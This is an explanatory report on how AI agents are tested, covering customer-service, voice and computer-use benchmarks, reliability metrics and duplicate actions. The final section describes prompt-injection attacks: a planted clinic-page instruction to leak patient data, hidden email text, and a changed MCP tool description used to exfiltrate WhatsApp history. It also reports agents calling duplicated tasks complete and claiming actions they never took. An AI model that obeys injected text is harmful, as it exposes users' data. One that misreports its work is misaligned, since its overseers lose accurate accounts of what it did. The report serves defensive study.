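Suppose a customer says their mobile data isn't working. The agent can look up the account and turn on roaming, but only the customer can check the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to explain what to do. To measure how much harder this makes the task, Barres and colleagues also tested the agent with all of the customer's tools. Success rates were about 20 percentage points higher when the agent could do everything itself.

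They also changed how tasks are made. A program builds each task from small problems, and each problem has three sets of functions:

- Initialisation functions create the fault, for example by turning on airplane mode.
- Solution functions fix it, using only tools that the agent or the customer has.
- Assertion functions test whether the fix worked, for example by checking that the phone has a connection.

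The program can combine several faults in one phone. It confirms that the solution functions solve the task and that the task stays unsolved if any of them is left out. The program produced 2,285 telecom tasks, and the researchers chose 114 of them. Telecom tasks are no longer graded against a single reference database. Instead, an agent passes if all the assertions hold at the end, which leaves less room for wrong reference answers.

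The third change concerns the simulated users, who also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found errors in 40% of the shop conversations they checked and critical errors in 12%, compared with 16% and 6% in telecom. The simulated telecom customer is more reliable because its phone is a program. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the model playing the customer runs a tool and reports the result, whereas a model with only written instructions might make up an answer.

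The simulated user still makes errors. According to OpenRouter, it sometimes ends the conversation before the agent has finished, reveals its hidden instructions, or keeps a stuck agent going until the run reaches its limit of 200 steps. OpenRouter always uses the same model for this role, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because changing it shifts every score. The use of different models to simulate the user is one reason τ²-bench scores from different papers rarely match.

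### Current scores in text

In early tests, GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the telecom tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 49%. By the spring of 2026, according to Sierra, the best text models passed about 85% of tasks across all three domains.

OpenRouter's more recent figures for the airline tasks, as of 20 November 2026, put GPT-5.1 first with 80.0%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B with 79.5%. The top 39 entries are within five points of each other, and repeated runs of the same model typically vary by two or three, so the order near the top means very little. A year-old model in first place also suggests that the test no longer separates the strongest models. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare providers, since the same model can score differently depending on which company runs it.

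The tasks have also been public since 2024, so models may have been trained on them. OpenRouter thinks this matters less than it would for a test of factual questions, because an agent still has to carry out a task it has seen before. This is reasonable, but a model that has memorized the right sequence of tool calls has less to work out. Test tasks can also reach an agent outside training. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* reports that the leaderboard withdrew the results of one type of agent because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

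Sierra has since released a third version, *τ³-Bench*, which corrects wrong reference answers in the older tasks, many of them reported by Amazon and Anthropic, and adds customer-service tasks for a bank with 698 internal documents. In the bank tasks, an agent has to find the right rule before it can act, and some documents mention tools that don't appear in the agent's list. At release, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed about 25% of these tasks. Even with the right documents in its context, it passed only 40%, so most of the difficulty wasn't in finding them.

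### A language model as judge

For behaviour that a database doesn't record, testers often give the record of an attempt to another language model and ask for a verdict.

LiveMCPBench, which tests agents that use many tools through the Model Context Protocol, uses a model to judge each attempt. The model first reads the task and lists the key points that a good attempt should cover. It then reads the agent's actions and final answer and decides whether the attempt succeeded. Both steps involve chance, so the model may judge the same attempt against a strict list one time and a lenient list the next.

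Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the whole test 23 times with the same agent and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. For comparison, if each of the 95 tasks passed or failed at random with the average probability of 69.4%, the standard deviation would be

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 4.7 points

The verdicts on many tasks must therefore have changed from run to run. The agent's behaviour also varied, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this from the judge's. Either way, a developer who tested an old model and a new one once each could easily mistake the variation for progress.

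The experts disagreed with 30.5% of the LiveMCPBench verdicts they reviewed, compared with 9.8% for τ²-bench. Advani found that confident closing messages can persuade judges too easily. Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend that software first check every fact it can, such as whether a calendar entry exists. A model then judges only what is left and cannot overrule a failed check. In a test they built this way, the verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases and were too strict in the other 19. The tasks differed from those in the older tests, so easier cases may explain part of the improvement.

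### The same tasks by phone

*τ-Voice* took 278 tasks from τ²-bench and had agents handle them as phone calls. The simulated caller is again a language model, but a synthesiser turns its words into speech in one of seven voices. In the realistic condition, software adds accents, background noise, coughs and lost fragments of audio, and the caller interrupts and murmurs "mm-hmm". In the clean condition, callers have American accents, wait their turn and call from somewhere quiet. The scoring is almost the same as in text, but a model checks what the agent said, because "fifty-four oh four" wouldn't match the string "54.04".

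In the March 2026 paper, GPT-5 passed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI passed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with realistic audio. Speech accounts for only part of this gap. GPT-5 could reason at length before each reply, while the voice models had to answer immediately. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason first, passed about 54%, only slightly more than the best voice agent with clean audio.

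Accents reduced the performance of xAI's agent by 38% relative to clean audio but made almost no difference to Google's. The voices were synthetic, so these figures may not apply to real callers. The researchers reviewed 91 failed calls and attributed 79–90% of the failures to the agent. Other parts of the test, mainly the simulated caller, caused the rest, so the scores are probably a little too low.

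The best voice-agent score then rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to Sierra's later *τ-Voice* announcement. The latest gain, 29 points in about two months, came from Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, an xAI model that can reason while it handles a call. That fits the explanation that missing reasoning caused much of the gap.

The same model scored lower when Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ran τ-voice, again with 278 scenarios. It got 52.1%, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, a second-hand source that doesn't explain the difference. Sierra keeps its official voices private and offers a script for generating similar ones, so the two tests may well have used different caller voices.

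### Checking words and actions together

*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven voice agents on a bank's card-support line. Callers wanted to freeze, cancel, replace or activate a card. Each agent handled 100 scenarios three times, for a total of 3,300 calls. The agents completed the task in 63.1% of calls, and individual agents ranged from 43% to 71%. Almost every call connected, so most failures happened during the conversation.

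One way to test task success is to have a model judge the transcript, the tool calls and the data they returned together. This catches an agent that says "Your card is frozen" without calling the tool that freezes it. It also catches an agent that correctly refuses a caller who can't prove their identity, but tells them which detail was wrong. The second mistake doesn't change the database, but it helps anyone trying to break into the account.

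The harder successor, *VAmoS Part Deux*, came out in September 2026. Meyer and colleagues moved the test to an electricity company's billing line, gave each caller two to four requests and selected 100 difficult combinations. In one task, a caller asks whether paperless billing is on and then asks to switch to it. The agent must verify the caller, report the current setting, read the email address aloud and wait for the caller to confirm it before making the change.

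Fourteen voice agents completed 29.1% of these calls. The background mattered a great deal:

| Background | Calls completed |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

Street noise did no visible harm, so loudness alone wasn't the problem. The agents mistook clear speech from a television for the caller's, answered it, or broke off their own replies because of it. Meyer and colleagues connected the agents to the test themselves and left noise reduction off in at least two of the connections, so a developer who tuned an agent for noisy homes might get considerably better results.

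The simulated callers believed they had achieved their goal in 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those calls failed the checks. A caller who hears "Your payment is recorded" can't tell whether the agent recorded it, or for what amount, so customer-satisfaction surveys would miss the same failures.

Meyer and colleagues also report the test's own faults in unusual detail. They excluded 402 of the 4,200 calls, mostly because the simulated caller had skipped a request, volunteered a figure it was supposed to ask for, or hung up early. The exclusions raised the completion rate by about two percentage points. They also compared their model judge with a conventional program on 744 checks, and the two agreed on 99.1%. A review of the disagreements found the program wrong about as often as the judge, usually because the program had misread a spoken number. Model judges seem to be much more reliable when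 asked a specific question, such as whether the agent quoted $65.52 before taking a payment, than when asked whether a call went well.

### Why the percentages don't compare

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, August 2026) is another test of voice agents, covering banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and walking directions. In the walking tasks, the agent has a map and must direct a pedestrian by voice without knowing which way the person is facing. The best of five agents passed a task on a single attempt 49.0% of the time.

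That agent was Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, the same model that scored 67% in Sierra's results. A Grok agent also led the electricity test:

| Test | Score | Tasks | An attempt passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-voice, Sierra | 67% | 278 customer-service calls | The final state is right and the agent gave the required information |
| τ-voice, Artificial Analysis | 52.1% | 278 customer-service calls | As above |
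| DuplexWorld | 49.0% | 144 scenarios in six settings | The final state is right and the agent met any further conditions, such as a required action or an efficient route |
| VAmoS, electricity | 44.7% | 100 calls chosen for difficulty | Every check on words, order and account changes succeeds |

Grok scored lower in September than in April, but this doesn't show that it had become worse, because the tasks, the callers, the noise and the rules for passing were all different. Meyer and colleagues deliberately kept combinations of requests that agents tended to fail, so their 29.1% is a poor guide to how often an ordinary billing call goes wrong. Even within DuplexWorld, where the software and scoring method stayed largely the same, one agent's success rate ranged from 20.0% in one setting to 67.4% in another.

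Scores also depend on the software around the language model. Six of the agents on the electricity line used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the same instructions and tools, but completed between 17.3% and 36.4% of their calls. The differences came from speech recognition, turn-taking and the rest of that software. An agent built with the Pipecat framework came first of eleven on the bank's card line and last of fourteen on the electricity line. The set-ups weren't identical, but the first ranking would have been a poor guide for a developer choosing a framework for the electricity line.

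Comparisons between agents are most reliable when the agents took the same version of a test under the same conditions. A developer who wants to know whether an agent can phone clinics needs to test it on phone calls to clinics.

### Tests of computer use

OSWorld gives an agent a virtual computer with ordinary desktop programs and a task such as changing a setting or editing a file. A typical task takes about 30 actions. When the agent stops, a script written for that task inspects the files and settings. Like τ-bench, OSWorld checks the final state, but on a whole computer.

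Agents now pass most of OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld test. R&D World (2026) collected scores that the companies had published by June: 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5.

Faulty tests cause some of the remaining failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five tests had recorded as failures and found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases, the agent had completed the task but the script hadn't detected it. In the other 4.7%, the task was impossible. One OSWorld task, for example, required the agent to display the battery percentage on a virtual computer that had no battery. A separate problem in the tests that use live websites was that some sites required visitors to prove they were human.

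For OSWorld-Verified, 17.5% of recorded failures were wrong verdicts. If that share also held for a model scoring 85%, its real success rate would be about 88%. The share is probably higher for the best models, because they make fewer real mistakes but are still marked as failing the broken tasks, so the last few points may be impossible to earn. However, Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures. Wrongly recorded successes, which nekuda's loose check on haircut bookings allowed, would make the score too high.

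The rate of wrong verdicts also depended on how each test checked results. WorkArena, which inspects specific records in business software, had no confirmed wrong verdicts among 24 failures. WebArena, whose checks include matching the agent's written answer, had five among 23 failures. In one of those five, the agent was marked as failing even though it had correctly listed five book recommendations.

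Because the top scores are now so close to the maximum, testers have moved to longer tasks. A task in OSWorld 2.0, a new test, takes people a median of about 1.6 hours. Vellum reports that Anthropic included OSWorld 2.0 in its results for Claude Fable 5.1.

### Whether a client would accept the work

Some work has no reference answer, so a script can't decide whether it is good enough and people have to judge it. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, each with a client's brief, input files and the work that a professional delivered. People compare the agent's work with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project in which the agent had to redesign a client's engagement ring, replacing an emerald-cut stone with a marquise-cut one, and deliver a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold.

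The index reports the automation rate:

automation rate = projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's / all projects

When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent did 2.5% of the projects as well as a professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

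Of the four methods, this one comes closest to measuring what a client cares about, and nobody has to foresee the right answer. It is also slow and expensive, because people have to examine every delivery. A ring with one slightly wrong facet counts the same in the rate as an empty folder, so the rate doesn't measure how much repair the rejected work would need. Reviewers can also miss faults that don't show in the finished files, much as the callers on the electricity line accepted payments that the agent had never recorded.

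A high automation rate is also weak evidence that an agent can handle errands like Joan's. The ring designer receives the whole brief at the start and can discard a bad draft before anyone sees it. An agent phoning a clinic has to get the details from a receptionist, who may act on the first thing it says.

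## Why success falls over long tasks and repeated runs

An errand like Joan's takes an agent perhaps 20 steps, from reading her calendar to emailing the clinic. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about two in three such errands without a mistake. If Joan gives it the same errand every six months, its chance of succeeding every time is even lower.

### How small errors add up

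The formula for a form with n fields also applies to an errand with n steps. If each step is right with probability p, every step multiplies the chance of success by p, so

P(success) = pⁿ

For 20 steps at 98%, this gives 0.98²⁰ = 0.67. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state the assumptions behind the formula. Every step has the same chance of being right, a mistake at one step doesn't change the chances at the next, and the agent never repairs anything, so a single mistake ruins the task. They also rearrange the formula to find the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s:

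n = ln s / ln p

An agent that is 98% accurate at each step has an even chance of success (s = 0.5) on a task of about 34 steps, and one that is 99% accurate has the same chance on a task of about 69. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can manage at a given chance of success, so an improvement that looks trivial on a short test can matter a great deal on a long task.

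Agents do repair some of their mistakes. Suppose the agent detects a mistake with probability d and then repairs it with probability r. A step now ends up right with probability

q = p + (1 − p) · d · r

If p is 0.98, d is 0.8 and r is 0.9, then q is 0.9944, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 67% to 89%. If five of the 20 steps are emails, phone calls or submitted forms that can't be undone, the chance is 0.9944¹⁵ × 0.98⁵, or 83%.

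Checking can also introduce errors. If the agent has a probability f of changing a correct step to a wrong one, q falls by p · f. In this example, checking does more harm than good once f exceeds about 1.5%, because there are 49 correct steps for every wrong one.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To test whether errors are independent, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that matched common words to numbers. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning, and most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best open model tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

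The researchers then edited the record to vary the number of wrong answers in it. The more wrong answers it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the record was correct. A likely explanation is that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of errors.

Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem, and GPT-5 could add up more than 2,100 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. So this cause of failure probably matters less for the best agents of late 2026. But a mistake can still carry forward in other ways during an errand. If the agent stores the wrong Friday, every later step that uses the date will be wrong, however well the model reasons.

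Long contexts also cause errors. *Aegis* (2025) examined steps at which an agent had misused a tool's output or broken a rule in the middle of a task. The model consistently got the same steps right when given them in isolation, so the surrounding material had evidently distracted it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that independent errors are a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. Runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, so pⁿ, which assumes independent errors, can underestimate the share of perfect runs, as it did for Gu and colleagues' spreadsheet forms.

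### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

While τ-bench's pass^k requires all k attempts at a task to succeed, an older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of them does. For a task with success probability p and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Nobody knows p exactly, so a tester runs the task n times and counts c successes. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n runs, and C(c, k) of them contain only successes. The estimate is therefore

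pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the tester averages it over all the tasks. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^4 is C(8, 4) / C(10, 4) = 70/210 = 0.33. Raising the observed rate to the fourth power gives 0.41 instead, but that shortcut is too high on average, while the formula with combinations is right on average.

The pass^k estimate is very noisy for a single task, however. *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates that an agent with eight successes in ten runs has an estimated pass^8 of only 2.2%. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%. A tester therefore needs many tasks, or far more than k runs of each.

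Two agents with the same average can differ a lot on pass^k:

| Success rates | Average | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 0.8⁴ = 0.41 | 0.998 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the others | 80% | (1 + 0.6⁴) / 2 = 0.56 | 0.987 |

A clinic whose agent answers every patient's phone call should judge it by pass^k, because the clinic can't discard the failures, which leave patients with the wrong appointment or none. The second agent would suit the clinic better, especially if staff took over the harder half of the calls. Someone who wants a draft of a letter can ask for four and keep the best, so pass@k is the better measure. That works only if the user can recognise a good attempt and the bad ones do no harm, and phoning the clinic four times to get one good call meets neither condition.

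Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it works alone.

The pass^k measure covers repeated attempts at one task, while a business handles many customers with slightly different requests. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) comes closer to that situation by testing ten versions of each of 33 types of office task and counting a type as solved only if the agent gets all ten right. An agent that typed commands solved 45.5% of the types with GPT-5.4 and 33.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the models tested, success stayed fairly high for creating a form, at 55%, but fell to zero in every category that required the agent to read or calculate a displayed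 value.

### How consistent agents are

The most detailed recent figures come from Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave 18 models 507 tasks from shops, hotels, insurers and support desks, and ran each task 20 times. A run counted as a success only if the final records were right, with nothing missing or extra.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
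|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average pass rate, but Kimi's successes are much harder to predict. Astra passed 231 tasks every time and failed 147 every time, so a business could find out which requests it handles and send the others to staff. Kimi passed 68 tasks every time, failed 31 every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

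Agents may be slightly more consistent than these numbers suggest, because the simulated customers worded their replies differently from run to run and the researchers counted server errors as failures.

Consistency also falls more slowly than it would if all tasks were equally hard. A model in *LOGIGEN* (2026) passed 81.6% of τ²-bench's shop tasks on a single attempt and 56.1% on all four attempts. If its success rate had been the same on every task, it would have passed 44% on all four. The model must therefore have passed some tasks more reliably than others.

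Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They turned off random token selection wherever a model allowed it, but results still changed between runs. They scored consistency on a task with success rate p as (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Scores remained low for all the models. Overall reliability, which also covers resistance to disruption and how well an agent judges its own chances of success, improved much less over the two years than accuracy did. Rewording a request affected the agents more than faults in their tools did.

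An agent can get a high consistency score by failing every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on tasks that required them to change course. The failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so retrying wouldn't solve them.

Voice agents are even less reliable. In Bhosale and colleagues' tests, GPT-Realtime-2.1 succeeded on 43.3% of single attempts. It passed 65.9% of scenarios at least once in three attempts, but only 21.2% all three times. One cause was that the agents misheard about one in six of the callers' spoken credentials.

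*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice systems on 213 scenarios. To pass, a system had to leave the database in the right state, follow the company's policy and speak details such as confirmation codes correctly. The median gap between passing a scenario at least once and passing it every time was 44 percentage points. The researchers' software reran conversations in which it detected a mistake by the simulated caller, so caller mistakes probably explain little of the gap.

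### What goes wrong

Li and colleagues sorted each failed attempt by its main visible problem. On average across 14 models, 80% were tool-use failures, in which the agent didn't recover from an error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. Another 10% ended with a wrong change to the records, 7% left the customer's request unresolved and 3% lacked a required change. The tool-use group is so broad that it needs to be broken down further.

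**Lost constraints.** When a task no longer fits in the context, the harness may replace older material with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* warns that such summaries can drop safety constraints from the start of the task, because they don't seem relevant until the agent breaks one. A summary could also drop Joan's "after work" requirement before the receptionist offers 10:00. Keeping the requirement in the slot table avoids this.

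**Wrong arguments** were the most common error when Laskar and colleagues switched from written to spoken requests. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in customer service. *FAMA* (2026) describes how an agent can take an identifier or a price from the wrong item in a long tool result.

Some runs fail because the agent **breaks policy rules**. It may do something the policy forbids, skip a required step, or wrongly refuse something the policy allows. Researchers disagree about which mistakes are most common. *MANTRA* (2026) attributes 76% of failures to skipped tool calls that were required and 2% to calls in the wrong order, while *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) finds that wrong order is the most common problem. The results may differ partly because *MANTRA* classified failures with fixed checks, whereas the other study used a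 language model. For example, if an agent changes a booking before confirming the caller's identity, the failure could be classified as a skipped step or as steps in the wrong order.

**Giving up early.** *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that treated a single "not found" result as final, when another search might have worked. In *MANTRA*'s customer-service tasks, the most common forbidden action was transferring the customer to a person too soon.

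**Repeating a failed action.** *ToolMATH* (2026) counts a repeat when an agent calls the same tool again with exactly the same arguments. Good figures on how often this happens are scarce. In Bhosale and colleagues' five office settings, every voice agent except the weakest made unnecessary tool calls in 50–83% of conversations, but many of those calls weren't exact repeats. A harness can easily detect an identical call and make the agent try something else, but sometimes repeating the request is the right thing to do.

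### A booking that times out

Suppose the clinic offers a booking tool, so the agent doesn't have to phone. The agent requests Friday at 16:30. The clinic's server saves the booking, but the network loses the reply. After 30 seconds, the harness reaches its timeout, the limit on how long it waits, and reports an error to the model.

An error message such as "busy, try again later" is easy to deal with, but a timeout is ambiguous. The request may never have arrived, it may still be on its way, or the server may have made the booking. Sending the request again could give Joan two appointments, and assuming it worked could leave her with none.

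Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested whether nine models would duplicate actions, using 25,930 runs with simulated services for payments, email and other work. When the action had succeeded but the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they looked up the record before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the first request was still on its way, the same lookup found nothing, and the strong models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

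Better reasoning can't solve the second problem, because until the delayed request arrives, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost. An agent that always completes the task when a request is lost must eventually send it again. If the original arrives after that, there will be two bookings.

Waiting helps if the clinic guarantees a maximum delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking resulted in exactly one action in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

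A more dependable solution is a unique request key, usually called an idempotency key, which lets the server recognise a repeated request:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key for this booking and saves it with the details.
2. It sends the key with the request.
3. The clinic's server makes the booking and stores the key with the booking number.
4. After the timeout, the harness sends the same request with the same key.
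5. The server finds the key and returns the original booking number without making another booking.

If the first request never arrived, the server makes the booking at step 5. If the first request is still on its way, whichever copy arrives second has no effect.

When Li made every action that could create a duplicate accept a key, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining problems arose when an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the second, for example by adding "-retry1". Li therefore suggests that the harness assign one fixed key to each intended action.

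*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a block of time. A retry that falls into the next block would get a new key, so it is safer to save the first key and reuse it than to compute it again. Servers also delete keys after a while. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) keeps them for 24 hours by default, so a retry the next day could make a second booking.

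Many services don't accept keys. With those services, the harness shouldn't retry automatically, even though ordinary network software often does. Automatic retries cut the share of Li's runs with exactly one action from 72% to 50%, because they repeated the action before the model could check. The agent should look for the booking, wait out any guaranteed maximum delay and look again. If no maximum is guaranteed, it should ask the clinic before sending anything.

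### Undoing, resuming and handing over

If Joan does end up with two bookings, the agent can cancel one. This is a compensating action, which makes up for an earlier action without erasing it. The clinic may already have sent two confirmations or turned another patient away. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later.

For an errand with several changes, the harness can store a compensating action for each change and run those actions in reverse order if a later step fails. The agent should book the Friday slot before it cancels the Tuesday one. If it cancelled first and the Friday booking failed, another patient could take the Tuesday slot before the agent got it back. The agent should send the email last because it can't be taken back.

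A harness can also save checkpoints, which are copies of the context, the slot table and the log of actions. After a crash, it loads the latest checkpoint and continues. Loading a checkpoint from before a mistake also removes the mistake from the context, which should help models that tend to repeat their errors. However, loading a checkpoint doesn't undo changes to the clinic's diary, so the log must record each request before the harness sends it. If the computer crashes before the reply arrives, the restarted harness finds a request with no result and can send it again with the same key.

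Xu (2026) tested this kind of recovery in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* by interrupting agents' actions and replaying them. Across 200 cases, each of the simpler set-ups repeated an action 117 times, while a system with a log, request keys and reconciliation (comparing the log with the other system's own records) never did. Without reconciliation, the system still produced no duplicates, but it couldn't determine the outcome of any of 100 actions that had taken effect just before a crash, so Joan wouldn't know whether she had an appointment.

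At that point a person should take over. Li's agents often asked for help when they had no way of checking an action. In those cases, the strongest models asked a simulated human operator 87% of the time and produced duplicates 13% of the time. They produced duplicates about 30% of the time when they could look up the record but the service accepted no key, because they relied too heavily on the lookup. The operator always answered correctly within 15 minutes, which a busy clinic cannot guarantee.

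One of Li's safeguards made models less likely to ask for help. After being told that the safeguard would check before any retry, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of delayed-request runs, down from 12%. Its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%, because the safeguard couldn't detect a delayed request either.

A useful handover gives the person enough information to act without starting again. For Joan's booking, the agent should pass on the requested time, when it sent the request, the key if there was one, and the result of each lookup. It should also make clear that Tuesday's appointment stands and that the clinic may still receive the Friday request. The agents in Li's tests rarely gave such warnings. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, they reported the task as complete.

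## Hostile instructions in what the agent reads or hears

Most of the failures described so far are accidental, but some of what an agent reads comes from people who want it to go wrong. Suppose someone breaks into the clinic's website and adds a passage to the appointments page telling AI agents to send patients' details to an outside address. If Joan Perry's agent complies, the passage is a prompt injection, which is text or speech from a third party that the model treats as an instruction from its user.

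### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

Ordinary software keeps instructions and data apart. If Joan's calendar has an entry called "Cancel gym membership", the calendar program stores those words as a title and never acts on them. A language model takes in the title, Joan's request and the clinic's page in the same way. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, describes its input as "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens". Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, also trace the problem to models' lack of a formal way to tell instructions from data.

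The harness usually uses special tokens to mark where the developer's instructions end and where a user's message or a tool result begins. But these markers are also part of the context, and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give them. In *ReAct*'s notation, the agent takes its next action with probability π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ contains both the clinic's page and Joan's request. Training can make the model very unlikely to send her details to a stranger, but it can't set the probability to exactly zero, the way constrained decoding does for an invalid token.

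If the agent ignored every instruction that didn't come from Joan, it couldn't complete the errand. The clinic's notice about phoning the front desk also came from outside, and the agent was right to follow it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that tool descriptions, too, are useful only if they influence the agent's behaviour. The agent therefore has to judge which outside instructions serve Joan's request, even when a good one and a bad one are on the same page.

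### What an attacker needs

An injection can leak private data only if the agent has access to that data, reads content from outside, and can send information out. Joan's agent meets all three conditions, because it has her date of birth, reads the clinic's page, and can send email, submit forms and talk on the phone. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak. Making a harmful change requires fewer conditions, because an attacker could have the agent cancel her appointment without learning anything about her.

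The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers Claude Fable 5.1, gives the example of an email with hidden text that asks for a month of internal messages. The same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that read it had a 0.1% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would comply is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

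This is the pass@k formula from the attacker's side. Joan needs her agent to resist every time, while the attacker needs only one success.

### Emails, web pages, tool descriptions and voices

Anyone who knows Joan's email address can send a message that her agent will read, and it arrives in the same inbox as her private messages. To use a web page instead, an attacker has to control at least part of it and wait for an agent to visit. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), another security company, Check Point, detected about five times as many injections in outside content in May 2026 as in March, and the May total approached 1% of the prompts it observed.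 Both companies sell protection, and they reported detections rather than successful attacks.

Tool descriptions are more dangerous in one respect, because the agent is supposed to rely on them. SmarterArticles describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs. A tool connected through the Model Context Protocol appeared harmless, but its description changed after installation. The new description made the agent misuse a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool to send the user's message history to a stranger. Approval prompts didn't help, because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool. A host could guard against this by storing each description when the user accepts it and asking for approval again if it changes.

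Speech is harder to attribute than an email or a web page because a phone line carries every voice near the receiver. Xu and colleagues treat whether speech was addressed to the assistant as a separate question, and the billing-line agents that answered a television got this wrong with no attacker involved. The agent also needs to know what the speaker is allowed to decide. The receptionist can offer Joan a slot, but she has no authority over which other details the agent should disclose. If the agent keeps memories between conversations, it could also store a stranger's remark as one of Joan's preferences.

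A voice agent has only a second or two to check any of this. Xu and colleagues cite research on attacks and defences specific to speech, but the measurements below come from text and screens, so they are weak evidence about phone calls.

### How AgentDojo scores usefulness and security

A defence is easy to build if usefulness doesn't matter, because an agent that does nothing can't leak anything. AgentDojo therefore measures both. It simulates an office with email and a calendar, a chat application, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have. Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every injection task in the same setting:

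40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases

Programs check the final state of the simulated accounts and, where necessary, the agent's answer. The researchers decided against a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.
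- Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of the 629 cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

Joan's errand with the altered clinic page would count as one security case:

| What the agent does | Useful under attack | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the appointment and ignores the passage | Yes | No |
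| Changes the appointment and sends her details away | No | Yes |
| Abandons the errand | No | No |

A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's incompetence. In 2024, more capable models were easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often tried the attacker's task and failed. Most models also lost 10 to 25 percentage points of usefulness under attack. The attacks' success depended heavily on the setting. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the chat application worked 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled so much of what the tools returned.

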